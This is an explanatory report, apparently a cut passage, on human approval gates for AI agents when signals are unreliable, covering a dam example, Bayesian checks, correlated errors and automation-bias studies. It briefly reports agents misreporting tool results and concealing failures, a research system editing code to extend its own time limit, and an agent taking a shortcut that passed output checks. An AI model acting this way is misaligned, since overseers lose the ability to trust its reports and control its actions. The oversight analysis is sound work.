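# Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions When Information Is Unreliable, and Whether People Can Verify Signals in a Crisis

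## What are human-in-the-loop requirements and degraded information?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that an automated system may not carry out certain actions until a person approves them. Laws, military policies and commercial software contain such rules, for actions as different as firing a missile and deleting a file. The reasoning is that machines make mistakes, and a person who checks each risky action beforehand can stop the bad ones. This works only if the person can tell which actions are bad, which usually depends on facts they cannot observe directly, such as a water level, the identity of an aircraft or the true sender of a payment order. The person has to rely on instruments and messages for those facts, and either can be wrong.

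Information is degraded when it is missing, late, out of date, noisy, contradictory, wrongly processed or forged. This is a particular problem for human approval because the system and the person often rely on the same source. If a broken sensor misleads both of them, the person's review won't catch the error.

### Agents, gates and loops

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through software or machines as well as answer questions. Experts have not agreed on one definition, but according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore regulator, most definitions describe a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents for programming, and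 did not count tools that only auto-complete code as agents. The difference matters for oversight because, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, people who use agents delegate discretion as well as labour. The agent chooses what procedure to follow, and the user may never learn what it chose.

An approval gate is the point at which an agent must stop and wait for a decision from a person, called the reviewer. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and then resumes as the reviewer has directed. Designers can set gates in advance. An agent can also request a review when it is uncertain, and the software that coordinates several agents can call for one when costs rise or behaviour looks odd. One example in the Singapore guidance is Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. By default,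 it reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends.

The term "human in the loop" predates current AI agents. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used it to classify robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The same distinctions apply to AI agents that move money or water.

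The term "human in the loop" is less precise than it sounds. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the human supervision was too limited to be meaningful. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that a pilot decides to launch but that then guides itself to the target with no human in the loop. The amount of human involvement varies too. IMDA distinguishes four levels: the person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, or merely observes. A company could adopt any of the first three and truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop.

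### One action through the gate

An AI agent might monitor a dam above farmland using two water-level sensors in the reservoir, a river gauge some kilometres upstream and a rainfall forecast. It can open the spillway, the channel that releases surplus water past the dam, but only after an operator in a distant control room approves. Opening the spillway floods the fields below. One night, the readings show the reservoir rising fast. Waiting would endanger the dam and everyone downstream if the readings are correct, but opening the spillway would ruin the farmland needlessly if they are wrong.

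Approving and refusing are both risky at the dam, which makes the decision harder than at most approval gates in software. When an agent tries to delete a database, refusing usually causes little more than a delay, and IMDA sensibly suggests that systems deny an action by default if no reviewer can be reached. At the dam, refusing or failing to respond could also cause harm.

The operator's decision relies on a reading that starts as a signal from a sensor in the water. A radio link carries the signal, software converts it to metres, and a database stores it before the agent reads it. Any of these stages can fail, and anyone with access to one of them can insert a false value.

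Next the agent interprets what it has read and proposes an action. False information can arise here even if every sensor works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that call a real tool with the wrong parameters or misreport what the tool returned. For example, an agent could query the wrong reservoir and still report the answer fluently.

The operator then receives a summary, perhaps two lines long: *Reservoir 40 cm below crest and rising 30 cm an hour. Recommend opening spillway.* Short summaries are useful because agents' full logs can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone who wanted to check how they reached the answer faced a log of 7,230 words. IMDA advises that approval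 requests be short and clear, with the risk or a confidence score attached, and without long logs or raw data. That is reasonable advice for a tired reviewer, but it means the agent shortens the information before the operator sees it. If the two level sensors disagreed and the agent discarded the lower reading as a fault, the operator would see exactly the same two lines.

Similar gaps appear in ordinary office and programming work. A list of planned steps shows what an agent intends to do, as *Waypoint* (2026) observes, but not which steps rest on guesses. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a data set and so changes the population that the analysis describes. The choice may be defensible, but the evidence for it is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. CodeBuddy attaches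 plain-language explanations to complex commands. For a command that copies a database, the explanation states where the copy will go and that the original will not change. A reviewer who can read the command can check the explanation against it, but other reviewers have only the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. They conclude that a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

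Before deciding, the operator can try to verify the report, which means testing it against evidence that does not depend on it. This requires an independent channel, a source that the same fault or forger would not also corrupt. If the sensor is broken, its raw feed does not qualify, though checking the feed is still useful for catching an agent that misquoted it. A camera pointed at a painted depth scale on the dam wall might qualify, provided its pictures do not travel over the network that an intruder has already entered. A phone call to someone who lives beside the reservoir might also qualify.

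What runs may differ from what the reviewer approved. Some of the developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of its work. Passi and Singh describe a case that casts doubt on that assumption. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automated research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster. An approval can also stay in effect after the facts behind it have changed. CodeBuddy lets a user permanently approve a type of command for a project, and its designers had to add a check for later commands that match the approved pattern but contain something extra. At the dam, an approval given at 2:10 may open the spillway at 2:40, when the rain has stopped, and confirmation that it opened will come from another sensor.

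### Six kinds of degraded information

Faults in information differ in what causes them and, more usefully for a reviewer, in whether they leave a visible mark.

| Kind | Example at the dam | What the operator may see |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The battery in the upstream gauge dies | A gap, or nothing at all if the summary omits the gauge |
| Late or out of date | The radio link drops and the database keeps the last value | An ordinary number, forty minutes old |
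| Noisy | Wind drives waves across a level sensor | A jumping line, or a calm average |
| Contradictory | One level sensor climbs while the other stays flat | Two numbers that cannot both be right, or the one the agent preferred |
| Wrongly processed | Software takes a reading in feet for metres | A clean, wrong number |
| Deliberately forged | An intruder feeds a rising level into the network | A clean, wrong number, perhaps with others that agree |

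The same source of information can be degraded in several ways. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of the road markings that a self-driving car relies on, which may be missing, damaged or deliberately manipulated.

An attentive person can notice gaps, old timestamps, jitter and disagreement if they reach the screen, but processing errors often leave nothing to notice. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, agents had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The speed signal was spiky, so the analysis had to smooth it first to keep the labels from flickering with the noise. A person can see that problem on a graph. A subtler error arose because one programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting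 for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

In another task at the same laboratory, an agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, and by luck the result fell within the permitted tolerance. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only by retracing the agent's steps, because the result would have passed a check of the output alone.

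Forgery differs from all of these because someone deliberately chooses what to falsify. An intruder may know which gauge the operator consults and falsify it first, and can choose a value alarming enough to prompt action but not so extreme that it looks absurd.

Summaries make it harder for the operator to tell what is wrong with the information. When an agent fills a gap with an estimate, averages out noise or settles a contradiction by picking a side, its work is useful and may well be right each time, but it also removes the signs that would have shown the operator there was a problem.

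### Three tasks behind one button

An operator who approves an AI agent's proposal to open a dam's spillway is answering three questions: whether the water is really rising, whether, if so, opening the spillway now and by that amount suits the situation, and who will be responsible for the flooded fields.

To judge whether the action suits the facts, the operator needs training in how much the dam can hold, how quickly the spillway works, and who lives downstream. To judge whether the facts are true, the operator needs access to evidence. Expertise helps a little there, since an engineer will distrust a reading that shows the reservoir rising a metre in ten minutes without rain. But when a false reading is plausible, an expert hydrologist has no great advantage over a novice who can see the water. Whoever pressed the button is answerable for the action, even without the training or access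 to evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the roles now bundled under "human in the loop" to separate traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts. Machine learning added another role, in which people's responses help train the system. With AI agents, one user tends to take on all these roles while also trying to do their own work.

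The record of an approval also doesn't show which questions the reviewer considered. *Waypoint* reports that engineers using HULA, a system that shows them a coding plan before programming starts, approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. That figure is equally consistent with engineers carefully reading good plans and with engineers hardly reading them.

Holding people responsible for decisions causes problems when they lack the evidence or authority to make them well. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It also gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020. The external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.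 An operator who can reject an agent's request in theory, but would have to explain that decision if a dam then collapsed, is in a similar position.

### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to rely on its output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it themselves, which is called automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline-style cockpits and defined the bias by the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

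*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides the errors into two kinds. A commission error occurs when people follow a machine's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contradictory information. The operator makes this error by opening the spillway at the agent's recommendation when the second sensor, on the next screen, shows a flat reading. An omission error occurs when people miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. If a stuck sensor shows a steady level while the reservoir fills, the agent proposes nothing, and an operator who relies on its alerts may not check the level.

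People can also rely on automation too little. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, contrasts over-reliance with "disuse", in which people reject automated advice that would have improved their decisions. An operator who has experienced several false alarms may dismiss a real one.

An operator at an approval gate reviews only what the agent proposes, so they can catch a false alarm but not a flood that the agent never reported. Someone still has to monitor the water directly to catch missed floods. How often reviewers wrongly approve or reject proposals has to be measured.

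## When can checking a signal tell a true one from a false one?

Even a reviewer who never tires and always reasons correctly is limited by the evidence. How well a check can tell a true signal from a false one depends on how rare real emergencies are, how reliable the instruments are, whether one fault could make several of them wrong at once, and how much time remains.

### What an alarm is worth

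Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The prior odds, which come from the base rate, are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. For a water-level sensor, the hit rate is the share of real emergencies that set off its alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal readings that set it off.

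Suppose 1 in 1,000 readings at the dam comes from a true emergency, and a sensor detects 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. The prior odds of an emergency are 1 to 999. An alarm is 99 times as likely in an emergency as in normal conditions, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, or a 9% chance that the emergency is real. The chance is this low because most readings are normal. In a million readings, the 1,000 emergencies produce 990 true alarms, and the 999,000 normal readings produce 9,990 false ones.

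If a second sensor of the same quality also gives the alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the odds of a real emergency rise by another factor of 99 and the probability reaches 91%. Out of the million readings, both sensors give the alarm in 980 emergencies and 100 normal cases.

Suppose someone also falsifies both sensors together in 1 of every 1,000 readings to show an emergency that does not exist. This adds about 1,000 forged alarms to the 980 true ones and the 100 accidental ones, and the chance that an alarm is real falls to 47%. Such rare forgery has this much effect because emergencies are also rare, and the chance depends on the ratio of forgeries to emergencies.

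| Evidence of an emergency | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, no forger | 91% |
| Two sensors that a forger may control | 47% |
| The same two, plus a third sensor that the forger would also control | 49% |
| The same two, plus a neighbour's report by phone | 88% |
| The same two, plus a camera that the forger cannot reach | 99% |

The camera in the last row is as accurate as the sensors. The neighbour is much less accurate, and would report a rise in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false ones, but the neighbour's report still raises the probability that the emergency is real far more than the third sensor does. Adding more sensors within the forger's reach could not raise that probability above about 50%, because forged and real emergencies are equally common here and both set off every sensor.

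The weak point in this calculation is the rate of forgery, which an operator can only guess. If 1 reading in 10,000 is forged, two alarms give an 83% chance of a real emergency. If 1 in 100 is forged, they give a 9% chance, no better than one alarm from an honest sensor.

### Agreement between sources that share a cause

Accidents can do the same damage as a forger. Two sensors may share a power supply, or a program that mistakes feet for metres. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

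rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The correlation is zero when one checker's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and it rises as the two fail on the same cases more often. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if they are not. At the dam, a correlation of only 0.1 between the two sensors' false alarms would raise their joint false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.11%. The chance that a joint alarm means a real emergency would then fall to 47%, the same as in the case with the forger.

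Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, but these models share errors too. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, then compared pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. They used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With the first, the correlation between paired models was 0.26 for mixed-family pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims in mixed pairs, against 9.8% in same-family pairs. With the second, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A second opinion from a different company's model may therefore add less than it seems to.

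*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) gives reason to doubt the many designs that call in a person only when two automated checkers disagree. It describes a triage system in which two AI agents were each wrong in slightly under 20% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases the system got wrong and 91% of the cases it dangerously underrated, so a person reviewing only disagreements would have seen none of these.

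Replacing the models does not help if all of them read the same bad data. For example, ten agents that read the same broken gauge provide only one piece of evidence about the water. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which studies groups of agents that vote on whether to act, lists corrupted search indexes, shared telemetry and common tools among the hidden links between voters.

A consistency test can catch some shared errors even when the truth is unknown. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a checker that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so it passes. A competent forgery would lead an honest checker to make this kind of error, so testing for consistency is weak protection against a forger.

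Additional agreement can make a claim less likely to be true. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups using figures from experiments, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of line-ups are badly run, so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses agree, then falls as more do. Witnesses at a properly run line-up make so many mistakes that a long unanimous run is more typical of a badly run one. Gunn and colleagues cite a rule in ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant if the judges condemned him unanimously.

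The dam's sensors are accurate enough that we would expect them to agree, but exact agreement between noisy sources can be suspicious. If five gauges that normally differ by a few centimetres in a storm all show the same figure, an operator has good reason to wonder whether they are still measuring the water level.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Unlike an alarm, which is either on or off, a report can look more or less suspicious, so a reviewer has to decide how suspicious a report must look before rejecting it. Signal detection theory separates this choice from the ability to tell true reports from false ones. *Beyond detection rate* explains that the theory places the evidence for each decision on a single scale. True and false items each have a range of values on that scale, and the ranges overlap.

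Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in standard deviations. The threshold or criterion, written c, is the point above which the reviewer calls an item false. Researchers calculate both from the catch rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a positive one means the reviewer leans towards accepting items as true.

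Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a pile of 10,000 reports, of which 100 are false.

| Threshold (c) | False reports caught, of 100 | True reports wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 1 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 2.3 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling true from false in every row, and only the threshold differs. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, note that the best threshold depends on how often each kind of item occurs and on the rewards for right and wrong answers. If all mistakes do equal harm, the best threshold in this example is 2.3, which lets through 90 of the 100 false reports. The neutral threshold is best only if missing a false report does 99 times as much harm as flagging a true one.

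When false reports are rare, telling reviewers to be as accurate as possible is therefore close to telling them to approve everything. Real reviewers will probably be less extreme, since Koß and colleagues report that people often move their thresholds less than they ideally would when the mix of items changes.

### Why reviewers miss what they rarely meet

Most of the evidence on how people respond to rarity comes from visual search, in which volunteers look for a target among other objects. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, cite a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues that used pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People missed even rarer targets more often in a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super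 Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, and missed 8% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds shifted towards "nothing there" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Expertise made no reliable difference. The shift was larger when people were told after every item whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that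 nothing had been there.

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people who miss a rare target often do notice it, but just after pressing the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 volunteers to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Volunteers who could not change their answers missed 10% of tools when half the pictures had one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 4%, 10% and 10% respectively. Fleck and Mitroff thought that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, were unlikely to make the same mistake.

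Radiologists also missed rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

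The clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Using the published error rates, the formulas above give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, which suggests that sensitivity was lower in the clinic and that the threshold also shifted. Inattention is one possible reason for the lower sensitivity. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

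Checking identity documents is closer to approving an agent's proposal than finding a hammer in a picture is, because the reviewer has to compare two things and decide whether to let someone pass. In *You shall not pass*, the share of fake IDs again affected people's thresholds but had no detectable effect on their sensitivity. If approval gates work in the same way, improving an agent so that it makes fewer bad proposals would also make reviewers more likely to approve each bad proposal that remains.

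### Checking time against decision time

A check is useful only if it finishes before the decision is due and at least one possible result would change that decision. Suppose flooding the farmland needlessly would do a quarter as much harm as leaving the spillway shut in a real emergency. The operator should then open the spillway whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 20%. An operator who trusts both sensors initially puts that chance at 91%. If the neighbour says by phone that the water looks normal, the chance falls to 69%, which is still high enough to open the spillway, so the call doesn't change the decision. An operator who allows for the forger starts at 47%, and the same answer lowers the chance to 17%, so this operator should keep the spillway shut.

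Evidence often arrives gradually, so the operator must also decide when to stop collecting it. If someone else sets when the decision must be made, accuracy should rise with the time allowed because waiting brings more information, as *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) explains. The strength of evidence worth requiring also changes near a deadline. In an experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best strategy was to require equally strong evidence for most of the available time, then lower that requirement rapidly at the end. Most participants did lower their requirement, but not in the best pattern.

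Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model what happens when a check may not finish at all. In their model, officers must work out whether a missile alarm is false before leaders have to decide whether to launch. If checks take y minutes on average and w minutes are available, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is:

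e^(−w/y)

If checking an alarm takes 20 minutes on average, 61% of alarms remain unresolved after 10 minutes, 37% after 20 and 2% after 80. These figures assume that checking times follow an exponential distribution, which Barrett and colleagues adopted more for mathematical reasons than because data supported it. They put the time available to check a missile alarm at anywhere from half an hour to effectively zero. In their model, having more time lowers the risk of a mistaken launch. If both the United States and Russia moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, even though false alarms would be just as common and take just as long to check.

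Time pressure also tempts organisations to accept less evidence. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require warnings from both satellites and radar in calm periods, but from only one of these sources in a crisis. An attack is more likely in a crisis, which justifies requiring somewhat less evidence. But with sensors like those at the dam, one alarm in a crisis is as convincing as two in a calm period only if the chance of an emergency has already risen from 0.1% to about 9% before the alarm sounds.

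Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) had earlier found, in *Accidental Nuclear War*, that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they were prepared to launch on warning alone. They estimated that under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Barrett and colleagues estimate a much lower yearly risk, partly because they also account for how rare such crises are and the chance that leaders would hold back.

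### How an adversary can use the deadline

A forger can choose how urgent a false emergency looks. At the dam, a false reading that puts the water 40 cm below the crest and rising 30 cm an hour gives the operator 80 minutes to check it, while a reading of 5 cm below the crest at the same rate gives 10 minutes. If checks take 20 minutes on average, the chance that the operator runs out of time before finishing rises from 2% to 61%. The forger could instead slow the check, for example by cutting the phone line, or set off several alarms at once so that the operator has to check them in turn.

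Which attack works depends on what happens if time runs out before the check is finished. If the operator opens the spillway whenever doubt remains, the forger needs to create urgency. If the system keeps the spillway closed by default, an attacker who wants the dam to fail can wait for a real flood and obstruct the check until it is too late.

Missile warning has had a similar weakness. According to Barrett and colleagues, US procedures in a crisis could treat the loss of a sensor to suspected hostile action as a sign of attack, so an enemy or a third party could have set off a warning by disabling a sensor, without forging a signal. They model false alarms as randomly timed but warn that terrorists might deliberately strike during a crisis or provoke one.

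Because forgers benefit from short deadlines, an unusually short one is evidence of forgery. Suppose that half of forged alarms at the dam leave less than ten minutes to act, but only 5% of genuine emergencies and accidental alarms do. If two sensors show an emergency with a deadline that short, the chance that it is real falls from 47% to 9%. An operator who refuses every request with such a deadline would stop about 500 forgeries in a million readings, but would also keep the spillway shut in 49 real emergencies.

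## How often do reviewers follow a machine that is wrong, and does time pressure make it worse?

An independent channel protects the dam only if the operator acts on what it shows, and automation bias can prevent that. Published experimental estimates of how often people follow a machine that is wrong range from about 7% to about 80%.

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from what researchers count. Some report how often people were also wrong in cases where the machine was wrong. Others report how often bad advice turned a correct answer into a mistake, as a share of all decisions, including those where the machine was right. Dividing by all decisions gives a far smaller number for the same behaviour.

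### Wrong advice without a deadline

Many of the experiments since the cockpit studies of Mosier, Skitka and colleagues have come from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs, which found that wrong advice from software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced these ratings, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

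| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated scans correctly about twice as often as the others, but they still misrated more than half of those scans.

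Reviewers can also be misled when a machine fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They made these omission errors even though they had the whole image in front of them. The study was small, and its organisers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

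False alarms affected readers more unevenly in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries). Some scans contained a harmless feature that the AI marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone and 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

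Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set a task closer to the office work that people now give to AI agents. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Everyone saw ten tables. The results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

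People caught some kinds of error far more often than others, so an overall catch rate means little unless we know which errors it covers. They rejected 82% of figures with a mistake such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures that the supposed AI had taken from the wrong year or category. They rejected only 31% of figures that broke the rules on which emissions to count, although those rules were printed at the bottom of the screen. Only 21% of people correctly judged a figure that was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. No group worked without AI suggestions, so we cannot tell how much of the error came from deferring to the AI and how much from the difficulty of the task.

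Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was about the same as that of the others (68% against 66%). An approval screen that requires a written reason for refusals but not for approvals could have the same effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. People treated the other seven suggestions about the same way whether the first three were all right or all wrong, and those who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

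In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in national security by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their own competence. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

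Reviewers may be about as likely to follow wrong advice from a person as from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent under both labels. If that holds more widely, replacing the AI with a confident colleague would not help the operator at the dam.

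### Distrust and selective acceptance

Reviewers often fail to benefit even from a good machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by copying the model, but they had no easy way to know that. Beck and colleagues also cite research in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall.

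Other experiments suggest that people follow advice mainly when it matches what they already think. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a study in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for a general automation bias and did not find one. Participants were instead more likely to follow an algorithm's negative verdict on someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach then ran their own experiment, in which 260 people chose job candidates with the help of an algorithm's scores. Some of them received scores biased against certain applicants. When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of this group had not noticed the bias. Yet the group as a whole changed more scores than people who received fair ones. So people can partly correct a machine's error without being able to say what it is, and researchers can easily miss this if they only ask whether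 people noticed the error.

Specialists can be selective too. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. The researchers scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

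The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help and crossed the 25% line to agree with it in only 67 of them. In 38 cases, or 7% of the total, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one, and in the other 29 they corrected a mistake. By this measure, switching to agree with the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Both can be true because a small error near 25% can change a decision, while a small improvement to an estimate of 60% does not.

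The 7% figure therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who compares it with the results for breast scans. It counts only complete reversals from right to wrong, as a share of all decisions, and leaves out cases in which the expert was wrong from the start and the AI agreed. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined those cases in the same group of experts. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's mistaken one and wrong in the same direction, the study's statistical model gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.25. When the two estimates were far apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. I would not put much trust in the exact weights, because it is hard to tell which of two nearby numbers a person followed. But the experts also reported more confidence when the AI agreed with them.

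A forger could get any false alarm past a reviewer who defers to every recommendation. A selective reviewer will question surprising alarms but approve those that fit what they already expect, such as a false report of a rising reservoir on a night of heavy rain.

Researchers also disagree about whether moving towards a machine's advice is a bias. Rosbach and colleagues found in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own estimate did. They treat this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has seen. But they also note that giving about half the weight to well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards the advice. Equal weighting alone is therefore weak evidence of bias. A better test is whether people give advice less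 weight when it is wrong, and an experiment with faces comes close to testing this.

### Adding a deadline

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final one. The system was right 92.3% of the time, a figure given in the instructions. It made six errors, two at each viewing time, on pairs that were relatively hard for a real system to classify.

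The aid raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped more when people had 2 seconds to look than when they had 10. At every viewing time, though, people with the aid did much worse than the aid alone, which scored 92.3%. They must have overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones.

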